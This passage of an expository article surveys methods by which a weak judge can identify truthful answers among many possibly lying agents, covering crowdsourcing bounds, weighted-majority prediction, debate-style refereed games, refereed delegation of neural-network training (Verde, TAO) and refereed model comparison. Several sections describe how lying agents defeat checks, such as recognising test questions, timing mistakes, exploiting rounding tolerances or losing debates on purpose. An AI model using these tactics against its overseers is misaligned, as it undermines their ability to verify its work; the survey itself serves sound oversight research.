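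With β = 0.5, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the judge needs 1/(0.5 × 0.01) = 200 ratings, or about 900 with the logarithmic factor. Each agent needs 1/(0.5 × 0.008 × 0.0001) = 2.5 million ratings. These figures leave out unspecified constants.

The judge could do 200 ratings in a few days, but a human worker who rated one fix a minute for eight hours a day would need 14 years to rate 2.5 million. AI agents could do it much faster, but with these numbers the theorem applies only to pools of at least 2.5 million agents, 250 times as many as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. This is because each agent must rate proportionally more items if there are fewer agents than items, and no agent can rate more items than exist.

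Even more ratings are needed if the reliable agents are less accurate. Suppose each rating is "good" or "bad" and a reliable agent agrees with the judge three times in five. The theorem still holds, but the possible loss in quality is three times as large as with agents who match the judge on average. Offsetting this requires an ε one third as large, which multiplies the ratings per agent by 81.

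It is unclear whether agents need to rate so many items. Steinhardt and colleagues hope for a bound of about log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²), which would be roughly 800 ratings per agent in this example. They also ask whether choosing items based on earlier ratings would reduce the number needed.

In a small pool, each agent can rate every item, and the judge can skip step 2. Suppose ten agents label every item "good" or "bad", seven may be lying, and the honest ones make no mistakes. The judge checks 128 random items and follows any agent who got them all right. A liar who is wrong about more than 5 percent of the items passes with probability at most 0.95¹²⁸, about 0.0014, so the chance that any such liar passes is below 1 percent. With 10,000 agents, only one of them honest, 270 checks also keep this chance below 1 percent.

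The agent that the judge follows may still be wrong about up to 5 percent of the items, and a liar can choose which. If the judge is searching 4,000 files for one backdoor, a liar can label every other file correctly, and 128 random checks have only a 3 percent chance of including the backdoored file. If honest agents never make mistakes, the judge does better to check an item on which two agents disagree, since this always exposes one of them. Random checks, however, can also measure the accuracy of honest agents who sometimes err.

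### More agents with less work each

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) studies pools in which each agent rates only a few items but there are very many agents. If each agent gives r yes-or-no ratings and honest agents make no errors, the judge can recover almost all the true ratings as long as more than a fraction 1/2^r of the agents are honest. With ten ratings per agent, this threshold is one in 1,024, and it rises to one in 357 if honest agents get a tenth of their ratings wrong.

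The case of two ratings per agent shows why this works. For any two items there are four possible pairs of ratings. If more than a quarter of the agents are honest, and enough agents have rated the two items, the true pair will make up more than a quarter of the reports. At least one of the other pairs then makes up less than a quarter, so the judge can rule it out. Doing this for every two items leaves only a few substantially different sets of ratings for the whole collection, and the judge can choose between them with some random checks. For example, if only "yes, yes" and "no, no" remain for every two items, then either all the items are good or all are bad, and the judge can find out which with one check.

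If exactly a quarter of the agents are honest, the liars can make all four pairs equally common for every two items, which makes the reports useless. The threshold therefore can't be improved.

However, Meister and Valiant's method needs on the order of N^r agents, where N is the number of items and r is the number each agent rates. With 1,000 items and ten ratings per agent, that is 10³⁰ agents. The number of checks does not depend on the number of items, but getting 90 percent of the ratings right when r is 10 still takes on the order of 10 million checks with their fast algorithm. A slower method needs about 280. These estimates all leave out constant factors.

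*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) reduced the trusted input to a single agent. Its method measures how often each pair of agents agrees. If honest agents err independently, and each has a fixed pattern of errors, their agreement rates have a regular structure. An algorithm uses this structure to split the pool into two groups, and the group with the trusted agent is the honest one. For yes-or-no questions, the method can in principle work with as few as five honest agents among any number of liars. But it assumes that the liars cannot see the honest agents' answers and do not imitate the honest pattern, which rules out the trick of shuffling the items.

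### When the truth comes out after each decision

Sometimes the judge can check predictions by waiting for the outcome. Suppose 64 agents predict each evening whether a server will fail the next day. The judge makes a forecast from their predictions and learns a day later who was right. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) starts from the halving algorithm, in which the judge follows the majority of the agents who have never been wrong. Each time the judge makes a mistake, at least half of those agents were wrong too, and the judge stops listening to them. If one of the n agents is always right, the judge makes at most log₂ n mistakes, which is six for 64 agents.

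If h honest agents are always right, this bound falls to log₂(n/h). In a pool of ten with three honest agents, the judge makes at most one mistake, because that mistake removes at least five liars and leaves the honest agents in the majority. These bounds hold for every sequence of predictions, so collusion doesn't weaken them.

Real honest agents are sometimes wrong, and the halving algorithm would eventually discard them all. Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm gives every agent a weight of 1, follows the side with more total weight and, after each of the judge's mistakes, reduces the weights of the agents who were wrong. If it halves them, each mistake cuts the total weight by at least a quarter, because at least half of the weight was on the wrong side. With n agents, the total is therefore at most n(3/4)^M after the judge makes M mistakes. An agent who makes m mistakes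 keeps a weight of at least (1/2)^m, and the total can't be less than that, so M is at most about 2.4(log₂ n + m). If the best of 64 agents makes ten mistakes, the judge makes at most 38.

A randomised version can bring the judge's long-run error rate as close as desired to that of the best agent. Another version never lets any agent's weight fall too low, so the judge can recover if a reliable agent turns bad and a different one becomes reliable.

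Liars can still choose when the mistakes happen. Even if only six forecasts in a year are wrong, liars could save those mistakes for the six days when a failure would do the most harm. The basic algorithms also require the judge to learn the correct answer after every round, and for some questions the judge never does. If the judge installs a program with a backdoor that nobody uses for years, for example, the judge learns nothing in that time about the agents who called it clean.

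*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) shows that the judge can often use fewer checks. If one agent is always right, the judge can skip the check when all the remaining agents agree. When they disagree and a fraction x of them are on the smaller side, the judge follows the larger side and then checks with probability 1/log₂(1/x). This probability is 1 for an even split, 1/2 when a quarter dissent, and 1/6 when one agent out of 64 dissents. With n agents, the expected number of mistakes is still at most log₂ n.

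With this checking probability, the judge makes as many mistakes on average before a check as the check can later prevent. Suppose the lone dissenter among 64 agents is right. The judge learns nothing from an unchecked mistake, but a check removes the other 63 agents at once, which prevents up to six future mistakes. If the judge checks one round in six, it therefore makes six mistakes on average before the liars are gone, the same as the original bound.

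If no agent is always right, the savings are less certain. In the worst case, the judge must check a fixed fraction of all T rounds to keep its extra mistakes, compared with the best agent, on the order of √T. If one agent is better than the others in every round by an average margin Δ, the method of Castro and colleagues needs only about √T/Δ² checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 rounds and a margin of 0.5, that is about 400 checks.

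Checking before deciding also helps, because the judge then gets the checked rounds right. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), the judge can look up the right choice in k of T rounds and gets no feedback in the others. If k is large enough, the judge's loss exceeds that of always following the best agent by at most on the order of (T/k)² log n. For a judge that looks up every tenth decision, this bound is on the order of 100 log n, regardless of the number of rounds.

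### Checks that agents can recognise

All these ways of using a few checks fail if liars know in advance which answers the judge will check. They can answer those questions honestly and lie about the rest. Every liar then has a perfect record, so the judge is left with several equally plausible candidates, and more checks of the same kind do not help.

A liar that recognises only some of the checks is also much harder to catch. Suppose the liar who is wrong about 5 percent of ordinary items recognises nine checks out of ten and answers those correctly. Each check now catches it with probability 0.005 instead of 0.05. Its chance of passing all 128 checks rises from 0.14 percent to 53 percent, and the judge would need about 1,300 checks to restore the original assurance.

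Many crowdsourcing projects use gold questions, whose answers the organisers already know. Liars may recognise these if they are unusually short or tidy, or if the organisers reuse them. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid gold questions, partly because open-ended tasks have no single right answer. Their judge rates a random sample of the real items after all the agents have submitted their ratings, so the liars cannot adapt to the judge's choices. In the work of Castro and colleagues, the judge likewise waits until the agents have made their predictions before deciding whether to check. A judge can usually wait like this because, as *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) notes, whoever runs such a project often controls the items, and only the labels can be corrupted.

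Collecting the answers first does not help if the judge can check only some kinds of items. Suppose the judge can evaluate a bug fix of 20 lines but not one of 2,000. The judge will then check only short fixes. The liars can see how long each fix is, so they can rate every short one honestly and every long one dishonestly without knowing which items the judge will draw. The judge's random sample then gives a guarantee only about the short fixes, although the judge most needs help with the long ones.

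## One honest agent against many: settling contradictions

A judge who can check only 20 lines can settle a dispute about 2,000 if one of the disputing agents is honest. The judge narrows the disagreement to a small piece on which the two sides contradict each other, and checks only that piece.

Suppose the judge wants to know whether any configuration of a firewall blocks every attack. An agent that says yes can name a configuration, but the judge has no time to try every attack on it. An agent that says no would need to present an attack for every configuration, which is also too much for the judge to check. If the two agents argue with each other, the first names one configuration, the second names one attack, and the judge tests only that pair. If the answer is yes and the first agent is honest, it names a configuration that blocks every attack. If the answer is no and the second agent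 is honest, it names an attack that gets through whatever configuration the first agent chose.

This game has two moves. Feige and colleagues extended the idea to games with many moves and to pools in which every agent but one may be lying.

### Expelling the loser

The judge describes a game to all the agents and asks which side wins if both sides play as well as possible. If the agents all give the same answer, it is correct, because at least one of them is honest. If they disagree, the judge picks two agents with different answers and has them play, each on the side it said would win. The judge checks that every move is legal, counts a failure to move as a loss, and expels the loser. The judge repeats this until all the remaining agents agree.

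An honest agent never loses, because it has chosen the side that can force a win and plays it perfectly. Every game therefore removes an adversarial agent, so the judge needs at most t games, or n − 1 if only one agent is honest.

Our example is generalized geography, a game that Feigenbaum (1998) describes in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*. Two players take turns moving one marker along the one-way roads of a map. They may use each road only once, and a player who cannot move loses. Our map has six towns, and the marker starts at S. Roads lead from S to A and B, from A to C and D, from B to D, and from D to E. No roads leave C or E.

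The first player can win by moving to B. The second player then has to move to D, the first moves to E, and the second is stuck. Moving to A would be a mistake, because the second player could move to C and leave the first player stuck.

Four agents now tell the judge who wins. Agents 1 and 2 say the first player, and agents 3 and 4 say the second. Only agent 2 is honest. Agent 1 also gave the correct answer, but its aim is to discredit that answer.

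1. Agent 1 plays agent 3. Agent 1 deliberately moves to A, agent 3 moves to C, and the judge expels agent 1.
2. Agent 2 plays agent 3. The moves are B, D and E, and the judge expels agent 3.
3. Agent 2 plays agent 4. The moves are B, D and E again, or agent 4 gives up, and the judge expels agent 4.

Agent 2 is the only one left, so the judge concludes that the first player wins. The judge has checked at most eight moves and never had to work out a strategy. A judge who had stopped after the first game would have reached the wrong conclusion.

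The judge avoids much more work in longer games. A game of 40 moves with two choices at each move can go in about a trillion ways. With ten agents, the judge needs to examine at most nine games, or 360 moves.

Generalized geography is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can quickly translate any question in PSPACE into a map on which the first player wins exactly when the answer is yes. The judge can therefore use the same procedure for every question in PSPACE.

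The judge does not have to read whole games. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistic Debate Systems*, proved that if the players write their moves in a suitable code, a judge can tell who won from a few randomly chosen bits, and the number of bits does not grow with the length of the game. In this version, the judge always accepts a true claim and accepts a false one at most a third of the time. Repetition can reduce this error rate.

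### Following a contradiction to its source

The judge can also settle a dispute without having the agents play. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (Hirahara, 2015) describes a method for questions whose answers follow from the answers to shorter questions of the same kind. When two agents disagree about a question, the judge asks both of them the shorter questions. If an agent's answers contradict its original answer, the judge expels it. Otherwise, the agents must disagree about one of the shorter questions, and the judge repeats the process with that one.

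On the map, agents 2 and 3 disagree about whether the player to move can win from S. Agent 3 says no, so to be consistent it must say the player to move can win from both A and B. Agent 2 says the player to move loses from B. The only road from B goes to D, so they must also disagree about D. The only road from D goes to E, which the judge can see has no roads out. A player at D therefore wins by moving to E, and agent 3 is wrong.

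The judge can settle some disputes in one step. Suppose each of ten agents submits what it claims is the cheapest work schedule that meets a list of requirements. The judge checks the schedules from cheapest to most expensive. The first one that meets the requirements is the best possible, because the honest agent's schedule is among those submitted and no valid schedule can be cheaper than that one. With seven liars, this takes at most eight checks. Hirahara uses the same idea to choose between two agents who each propose a different solution to a logic problem as the best.

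### When replies are anonymous

To expel the loser, the judge has to know which agent made each move. If replies are anonymous, the judge could follow up every one, but the number of positions might grow tenfold with each move. Feige and colleagues' first theorem shows that the judge can still decide every question in PSPACE with one honest agent and without tossing coins.

The judge keeps a table of positions that starts with only the opening position. The two sides of the game still take turns, but any agent can propose moves for either side. In each round, an agent may pass or submit one reply. To reply, it picks a column of the table and makes a legal move in every position in that column. Each reply becomes a row of the next table. The judge rules that the side to move wins if all the agents reply in the same round, and that it loses if they all pass.

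The honest agent replies only if the side to move can win from every position in some column. It then makes a winning move from each of those positions, which creates a row of positions that are all lost for the side that moves next. In the next round the honest agent passes. The liars can pick any column, but every column crosses the honest agent's row, so each of their replies includes a move from a lost position. The judge's next table puts the positions resulting from these moves in one column. The side to move can win from every position in that column, so the honest agent can reply again.

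The honest agent therefore replies on the turns of the side that should win and passes on the other side's turns. The agents cannot all pass when the side that should win is moving, or all reply when the other side is, so the verdict is always correct. With ten agents, the table never has more than nine rows and nine columns, because a tenth reply ends the game. The judge learns the answer but not which agent was honest.

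The same method works with a single truthful agent whose messages an adversary can block or replace. This agent is the noisy oracle in the paper's title. Suppose each reply has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through unaltered. The judge can ask for each move 100 times and treat the replies as coming from 100 anonymous agents, at least one of them honest. The chance that no genuine reply arrives for a given move is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent. Over a game of 40 moves, the chance of this happening at least once is about 0.1 percent.

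### The limit when liars hear everything

Feige and colleagues' second theorem is that the judge cannot decide problems outside PSPACE if everyone hears every message and the liars hear the honest agent's reply before giving their own. This holds even if there is only one liar and the judge tosses coins in secret.

To prove it, Feige and colleagues show that a computer with polynomial memory could work out the correct answer without any agents. The possible conversations form a tree. In each round, an agent arguing for "yes" sends a message, then an agent arguing for "no", and then the judge. At the end of each conversation, the computer counts the sequences of coin tosses that would have led to that conversation and made the judge say yes. It then works backwards, combining the counts from the branches at each message. It takes the largest count if the "yes" side is speaking, the smallest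 if the "no" side is, and the sum if the judge is. The answer is yes exactly when the final total is more than half of all possible sequences of coin tosses.

The tree is exponentially large, but the computer can explore one branch at a time and store only the running counts along that branch. This takes polynomial memory, so the question is in PSPACE.

The "no" side always speaks second in this tree. If the correct answer is yes, the liar is on the "no" side and hears the honest agent first, so the tree matches the actual speaking order. If the correct answer is no, the tree lets the honest agent hear the liar first, an advantage it doesn't actually have, which can only lower the total. The proof fails if the liars have to speak first, as in the earlier trick with two bits.

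### Asking each agent in private

The proof also fails if the judge questions the agents separately. An agent that has not heard the other's messages cannot adapt to them, so it must behave the same way on many branches of the tree. A computer can therefore no longer evaluate the branches one at a time.

Feige and colleagues left open whether private questions would let the judge decide more. Feige and Kilian answered this in *Making Games Short* (1997) by studying refereed games, in which two agents with opposite claims answer a weak judge, who decides between them. According to the summary in Kol and Raz's *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014), the judge can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE with one round of private questions, and exactly those in EXP with polynomially many rounds. Private questions therefore add something only if EXP is larger than PSPACE, which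 complexity theorists expect but have not proved.

The upper limit comes from game theory. Koller and Megiddo (1992) found an algorithm that computes the best strategy in a two-player game with hidden information, if the player remembers everything it has seen and done. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. *Short Quantum Games* (Gutoski, 2005) explains that the tree of a refereed game is at most exponentially large, so exponential time is enough to determine which side wins.

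To show that the judge can reach this limit, Feige and Kilian used arithmetisation, which rewrites the steps of a computation as values of polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable have the same value at no more than d points. A false polynomial is therefore wrong almost everywhere, so the judge can expose it by checking one point that the liar could not predict.

Kol and Raz's one-round protocol keeps that point secret by questioning the agents privately. The judge asks one agent for the polynomial that gives the values along a curve, and the other for the values along a line that crosses the curve. Neither agent knows where they cross. If the polynomials have degree 50 and there are 10,000 possible crossing points, a false polynomial has at most a 0.5 percent chance of giving the correct value at the crossing.

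When the two agents disagree at a crossing, the judge has to find out which is wrong. The judge works out one value directly from the input and uses it to check one agent's polynomial. If the polynomial passes, the judge uses it to calculate the value the other agent's polynomial should have at a secret point, and keeps alternating between the agents until it reaches the disputed result. The agent who sent the first polynomial to fail is the one who is wrong. If the agents knew each other's questions, a liar could find the crossing and send a false polynomial that was correct there.

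In a larger pool, the judge can replace each game with such a contest. Nine liars don't gain by colluding, provided that the judge chooses new random questions for every contest and nobody can listen in on the honest agent. But the chances of error add up, as they do in Hirahara's analysis of elimination with a judge who tosses coins. If the honest agent has a 0.1 percent chance of losing each contest, its chance of being expelled over nine contests is at most 0.9 percent.

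The judge can decide even harder questions if the agents cannot adapt their answers to earlier questions. Feigenbaum reports that the limit rises from EXP to NEXP if the agent arguing for "yes" cannot remember what it has already said. Hirahara assumes that every agent's answers are fixed in advance, as they would be if the judge could restore an agent's saved state before each question. One honest agent among many is then enough for the judge to decide the hardest questions in EXP^NP, which contains NEXP. If EXP^NP is larger than NEXP, no judge could reliably check a single untrusted agent's answers to these questions.

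These gains may not extend to questions that depend on human judgement. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* notes that the EXP result relies on arithmetisation, and nobody can rewrite an expert's opinion as a polynomial. The expert can say whether a clause in a contract is fair, but can't give an answer at the intermediate values where the judge would need to check the polynomial. Open games don't have this problem, because the players can narrow their dispute to a single clause and the judge can then ask the expert about it.

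### Two debaters picked at random

Letting two randomly chosen agents debate and accepting the result would take less work, but the pair would usually leave out the honest agent. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if only one agent is honest, just nine of those pairs, or 20 percent, include it. In the other 80 percent, both debaters can give the same false answer, or one can lose to the other on purpose. Overall, the judge may be right only one time in five, which is worse than tossing a coin. With one honest agent in 10,000, the figure falls to one time in 5,000.

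Taking a majority vote over many random debates makes this worse, because four out of five debates can go wrong. The vote works if enough agents are honest. With three honest agents in ten, 24 of the 45 pairs include at least one of them, so if every pair debates, a majority of the verdicts will be correct. With two honest agents, only 17 pairs include one, and the vote fails. Elimination works in all these cases and needs at most nine debates instead of 45.

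The honest agent must therefore be able to enter every dispute. It must be able to object when two liars agree on a false answer, and to take over and restart the defence from the beginning when a liar defends the correct answer badly. In the example, the first player could not win after agent 1 moved to A, even with perfect play, and agent 2 won because it played a new game from S.

Liars can use the same right to dispute a correct verdict. This takes up the judge's time, but each liar can do it only once, because it loses the dispute and the judge expels it.

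### What the honest agent must be able to do

These guarantees require the honest agent to win every game in which it is right. It can do so because Feige and colleagues assume that every agent has unlimited computing power. The liars can use that power to break any code and foresee the consequences of every move, but they still cannot beat an opponent that has a winning position and never makes a mistake.

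An agent with limited computing power can know the correct answer and still lose. An honest agent that knew the first player could win on the map, but did not see why, might move to A. The judge would then expel it, as it expelled agent 1 for losing on purpose. The judge could also expel an honest agent after misjudging a single move.

Even rare mistakes matter when the honest agent is alone. If it wins 99 percent of the games it should win, and its mistakes are independent, it survives nine liars with probability 0.99⁹, or 91 percent. If it wins 90 percent, its chance of surviving falls to 39 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving 9,999 liars, it must lose at most about one game in 95,000.

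A few more honest agents make the judge much more reliable. With three honest agents and seven liars, the liars have to win three games before they lose seven. If each honest agent wins 90 percent of its games, the judge is correct about 95 percent of the time. This assumes the honest agents make their mistakes independently. If they all misplay the same position, the liars can steer every game towards it, and three honest agents are no better than one.

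## Checking long computations and comparing models with one honest agent

An honest agent can know who wins a game and still misplay it. This is much less likely when the agents disagree about the output of a program, because the honest agent only has to run the program and report what happened. Suppose the judge has a scanner that searches code for known kinds of backdoor. A full scan of the two million lines takes 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, and the judge can run only a few of them. The judge asks all ten agents to run the scan, and they report different results.

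Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) that the judge can find the correct result as long as one agent is honest, even if all the others collude. The judge also learns which agents cheated.

### Finding the first wrong step

A computer's state is everything in its memory at a given moment, and each step of a program turns one state into the next by a fixed rule. If two agents start from the same state and end with different results, there must be a step where they go from the same state to different states. The judge looks for that step and runs it.

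States are too large to send, so the agents send hashes of them. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same hash, so an agent that has sent the hash of one state cannot later substitute a different state.

Suppose a program has 16 steps, and agents 1 and 2 disagree about the result. The judge repeatedly asks both for the hash of the program's state halfway through the range of steps still in doubt.

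1. After step 8 the hashes match, so the judge turns to steps 9 to 16.
2. After step 12 they differ, which leaves steps 9 to 12.
3. After step 10 they match, which leaves steps 11 and 12.
4. After step 11 they differ, so the judge has to run step 11.

Each question halves the range. A program of 16 steps takes four questions, and the scan of 2⁴⁰ steps takes 40.

The judge doesn't need the whole state to run step 11, because a single step reads and changes only a few words of memory. The agents build each state's hash as a tree, hashing every word, then every pair of hashes, until one hash remains at the top. To prove that a word belongs to the state, an agent sends the word and the hashes that the judge needs to recalculate the top one. For a memory of 2³⁰ words, that is 30 hashes, or about a kilobyte. The judge checks the words that step 11 reads, works out what the step should write and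 calculates the new top hash. At least one of the two agents reported a different hash, and the judge expels any agent that did.

An honest agent never loses such a dispute, so the judge can expel the liars one by one, as in the games. When two liars face each other, the state they agree on may be false, but the judge still expels at least one of them. Seven liars can therefore cause at most seven disputes, or 280 questions.

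As in the games, a liar may support the correct result and lose on purpose, so a result stays a candidate as long as any remaining agent supports it.

Unlike the games of Feige and colleagues, this method assumes that liars have limited computing power, because a liar who could find two states with the same hash could switch between them during a dispute. *Refereed delegation of computation* also describes a version that needs no hashes and only one round of questions. It builds on Feige and Kilian's private questions about polynomials, and works for computations that finish very quickly when split among many processors.

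The three researchers also built Quin, a prototype that handles ordinary Windows programs. They tested it on live cloud servers and found it practical for both the servers and the client.

### Honest machines that disagree

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. Here a state includes all the network's weights, and hashing it takes about 15 seconds for a model with eight billion parameters. Hashing after every training step would be too slow, so the agents save only some states, called checkpoints.

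With 100 checkpoints, the agents send their 100 hashes at once, and the judge finds the first one on which they disagree. The agents then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one, with 100 new checkpoints. Three rounds are enough to narrow a million steps down to one. The repeated training adds less than 1.1 percent to the agents' work, but the checkpoints of an eight-billion-parameter model fill a few terabytes. With 20 checkpoints, the storage falls to a few hundred gigabytes and the repeated work rises to just under 6 percent.

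Even one training step is too much for the judge to run, so the agents list hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation in the step, such as a matrix multiplication. The judge runs only the first operation where their lists differ. This takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

Honest agents can get different results, which is the harder problem. Suppose computers keep three significant digits and have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If one computer starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. Another computer might start with 0.4 + 0.4, get 0.8, then add 100 and round 100.8 to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but different graphics processors (GPUs) add long lists of numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly. The hashes then differ too, and the judge may expel an honest agent for using different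 hardware.

Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that makes every machine do its additions in the same order. RepOps slows large matrix multiplications by less than 30 percent. Training and running a Llama model with one billion parameters took about 60 percent longer. Refereed delegation always takes at least twice as much computing as the job alone, because at least two agents must do the whole job, but they put the total at less than ten times as much. They estimate that a cryptographic proof from a single agent takes at least 10,000 times as much.

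*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) accepts small differences between outputs instead of preventing them. One agent runs the model and posts a hash of the result. The result becomes final unless somebody challenges it within a set time. In a dispute, the challenger picks the first part of the network where the outputs differ by more than a tolerance, and the agents keep dividing that part until they reach a single operation. When nobody challenges the result, TAO adds 0.3 percent to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters.

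Liars can exploit the tolerance. Yao and colleagues calculate the largest rounding error that the rules of computer arithmetic allow, which an honest agent never exceeds. But this limit is so loose that up to 2.4 percent of their attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded. Tolerances based on measurements from real GPUs are 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models, and none of the attacks succeeded against them. This is good evidence that the tighter tolerances stop the attacks they tried, but it doesn't prove that they would stop a better one.

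When the loose limit can't settle a dispute, TAO has a small committee check the last operation against the measured tolerances, and a majority of the committee must be honest. If the judge drew three members at random from the ten agents, seven of them liars, the committee would have an honest majority only 18 percent of the time. TAO needs a committee partly because its coordinator may be a program on a blockchain that cannot run the operation. A trusted judge who can run one operation could do the check alone, so one honest agent would again be enough.

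If every agent is dishonest, a dispute protocol still exposes every agent that loses a dispute, as Arun and colleagues point out, but the judge accepts the result from the last liar remaining.

### Disputes with thousands of claimants

Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum and Optimism use similar disputes, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). One participant posts a result, and others have a limited time to dispute it. When anyone can join, an attacker can submit thousands of false claims to delay the correct result or wear out the honest participant.

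Suppose one honest claimant faces 9,999 false ones over the scan of 2⁴⁰ steps. Each dispute takes 40 questions, and claimants have an hour to answer each question. The false claimants will use the full hour every time. If the judge holds the disputes one after another, the last could end almost 46 years after the first begins.

For more than two agents, Arun and colleagues suggest a knockout tournament, in which at least half of the remaining claimants drop out at each stage. With 10,000 claimants, 14 stages are enough, and they take 560 hours, or about 23 days. The honest agent has to win at most 14 disputes.

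Holding all the disputes at once would take only 40 hours, but the judge doesn't know which claimant is honest, so every claimant would have to be paired with every other, in about 50 million disputes. The honest agent would have to answer 9,999 questions an hour.

Longer answers can also shorten the tournament. If each answer divides the disputed range into 1,024 parts instead of two, four questions narrow a dispute over 2⁴⁰ steps to a single step, and the tournament takes 56 hours. Each answer contains 1,023 hashes, about 33 kilobytes.

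Open systems can make false claims expensive by requiring a deposit that the loser forfeits, as TAO does. A large deposit deters attackers but may also keep out an honest agent who cannot afford it. A judge with a small, fixed pool does not need deposits, because expelling the losers is enough.

### Choosing the better of two models

A judge can use refereed delegation to determine what a known program outputs, but not which of two AI models predicts the world more accurately. That would require giving the agents a program that outputs the truth about the world, and the judge has no such program.

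*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies this question with two agents, one of them honest. In its example, two models predict how proteins interact. Testing a single prediction requires making the proteins, purifying them and imaging them with an electron microscope. The judge wants to find the more accurate model but can run very few such tests.

The procedure picks a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. It can fail to do so, but only with a small probability that the judge can choose. If ε is 0.1 and the better model is wrong once in a million predictions, the chosen model is wrong at most 1.1 times in a million. A judge who tested random predictions would need many millions of tests to detect such a small difference.

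The judge saves most of these tests by ignoring every question on which the models agree. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, so exactly one model is right wherever they differ. Let a be the probability that only the better model is wrong, b the probability that only the worse one is, and c the probability that both are. If the worse model's error rate is more than 1 + ε times the better one's, then

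b + c > (1 + ε)(a + c), and therefore b > (1 + ε)a.

On questions where the models differ, the better model is therefore wrong less than 1/(2 + ε) of the time, which is 47.6 percent when ε is 0.1. The judge can distinguish this rate from 50 percent with a number of tests that grows as 1/ε², however rarely the models differ. For 99 percent certainty, the procedure uses about 32,000 tests when ε is 0.1 and about 660 when ε is 1.

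The agents can do all but one of these tests. The judge asks both agents for each result and accepts it when they agree, since one of them is honest. The first time they disagree, the judge does that test itself and from then on relies only on the agent that was right. With seven liars in the pool, the same method would require the judge to do at most seven tests, because each one exposes at least one liar.

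Someone still has to carry out the 32,000 tests, and if the agents have no laboratory, the judge must do them all. The tests must also give the same result every time. Otherwise two honest agents may report different measurements, as with rounding errors, and the judge will conclude that one of them is lying.

### Examples that neither agent can choose

If the models differ only on extremely rare questions, the judge may never come across one. It could ask the agents for some, but the liar would choose questions on which the worse model happens to be right. Canetti and colleagues solve this with a procedure they call certifiable sampling.

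In the simplest case, all questions are equally likely. The judge first finds how many of them the models differ on. Suppose the number is 1,000. The judge then draws a random number from 1 to 1,000, say 617, and asks both agents for the 617th such question in a fixed order. If the agents name different questions, the judge checks whether the models differ on each one and whether exactly 616 such questions come before it. Only the right question passes both checks, and neither agent can influence which question that is, because the judge chose its position at random.

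The judge verifies these counts by bisection. Suppose the models differ on four of eight questions, two in each half, but the liar claims they differ on five.

1. The liar has to divide the five between the two halves. It claims three in the first half and two in the second. The honest agent points to the first half.
2. The liar divides the three into one for questions 1 and 2, and two for questions 3 and 4. The honest agent knows that the models differ on question 3 but not on question 4, and points to the second pair.
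3. The liar now has to claim that the models differ on both questions. The honest agent points to question 4. The judge puts it to both models, gets the same answer twice and rejects the liar's count.

A false total requires a false count for at least one half, so a lying agent cannot avoid being caught. The agents then swap roles, and the judge accepts the count that passes the check. For 2⁵⁰ questions, each check takes 50 rounds. When some questions are more likely than others, the judge uses sums of probabilities instead of counts.

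### When some errors are larger than others

Counting errors is not enough when a model predicts a quantity, such as the distance between two atoms. A single question may account for nearly all of the model's loss (its average error), and a sample that treats all disagreements equally could miss that question.

Canetti and colleagues therefore draw each question with probability proportional to the distance between the two predictions. If the predictions are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. For each question drawn, the judge calculates each model's share of the two models' combined error, then picks the model with the smaller average share across the questions.

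This method guarantees only that the chosen model's loss is at most 3 + ε times that of the better model. Let L be the better model's loss, and suppose the other model's loss is more than (3 + ε)L. The two predictions are then more than (2 + ε)L apart on average, because the distance between them is at least the difference between their errors. With the adjusted probabilities, the better model's average share of the error is at most L divided by this average distance. That is less than 1/(2 + ε), and so below one half, which means the judge picks the better model. If the ratio between the losses is 3 or less, the argument doesn't guarantee that choice, so the judge could end up with a model that is off by three units on average when the other is off by only one.

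### What the judge needs and what the agents must compute

Canetti and colleagues also proved several impossibility results. All of them already include a trusted judge, so they don't need to be transferred to that setting.

The judge must be able to choose which questions to test. Suppose two models differ on a single question that comes up with probability η, and one of the models is always right. A dishonest agent can behave exactly as an honest agent would if the other model were right. A judge who only receives random questions with their correct answers cannot tell which model is right until that question comes up, which takes on the order of 1/η examples. A similar argument shows that the judge must be able to look up how likely a given question is.

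The honest agent may have to do far more work than the judge. Suppose each question consists of d bits, and each model answers "yes" to one secret question and "no" to all the others. One of the models matches the truth. An agent that can only query the models learns nothing useful until it hits one of the secret questions, which takes on the order of 2^d attempts, or about 10¹⁵ for d = 50.

Canetti and colleagues used 3SAT to show that reading the models' code doesn't, in general, help an agent find the secret questions faster. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition involves three variables and rules out one combination of their values.

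Given any 3SAT formula, we can define two models that each take a setting of the variables. Model 1 answers "yes" if the setting satisfies the formula and the first variable is true, and Model 2 answers "yes" if the setting satisfies the formula and the first variable is false. We choose one of the models at random to be the truth. If the formula has a solution, the models differ, and only the chosen one has an error rate of zero. A procedure that guarantees an error rate within a factor 1 + ε of the better model's must therefore usually find the chosen model. If the formula has no solution, both models always answer "no", and the judge can only guess which was chosen. We can therefore solve 3SAT by running the procedure several times and seeing how often the judge picks the chosen model. This means that either the judge or the agents must do about as much work as solving 3SAT takes, apart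 from a factor equal to the number of conditions.

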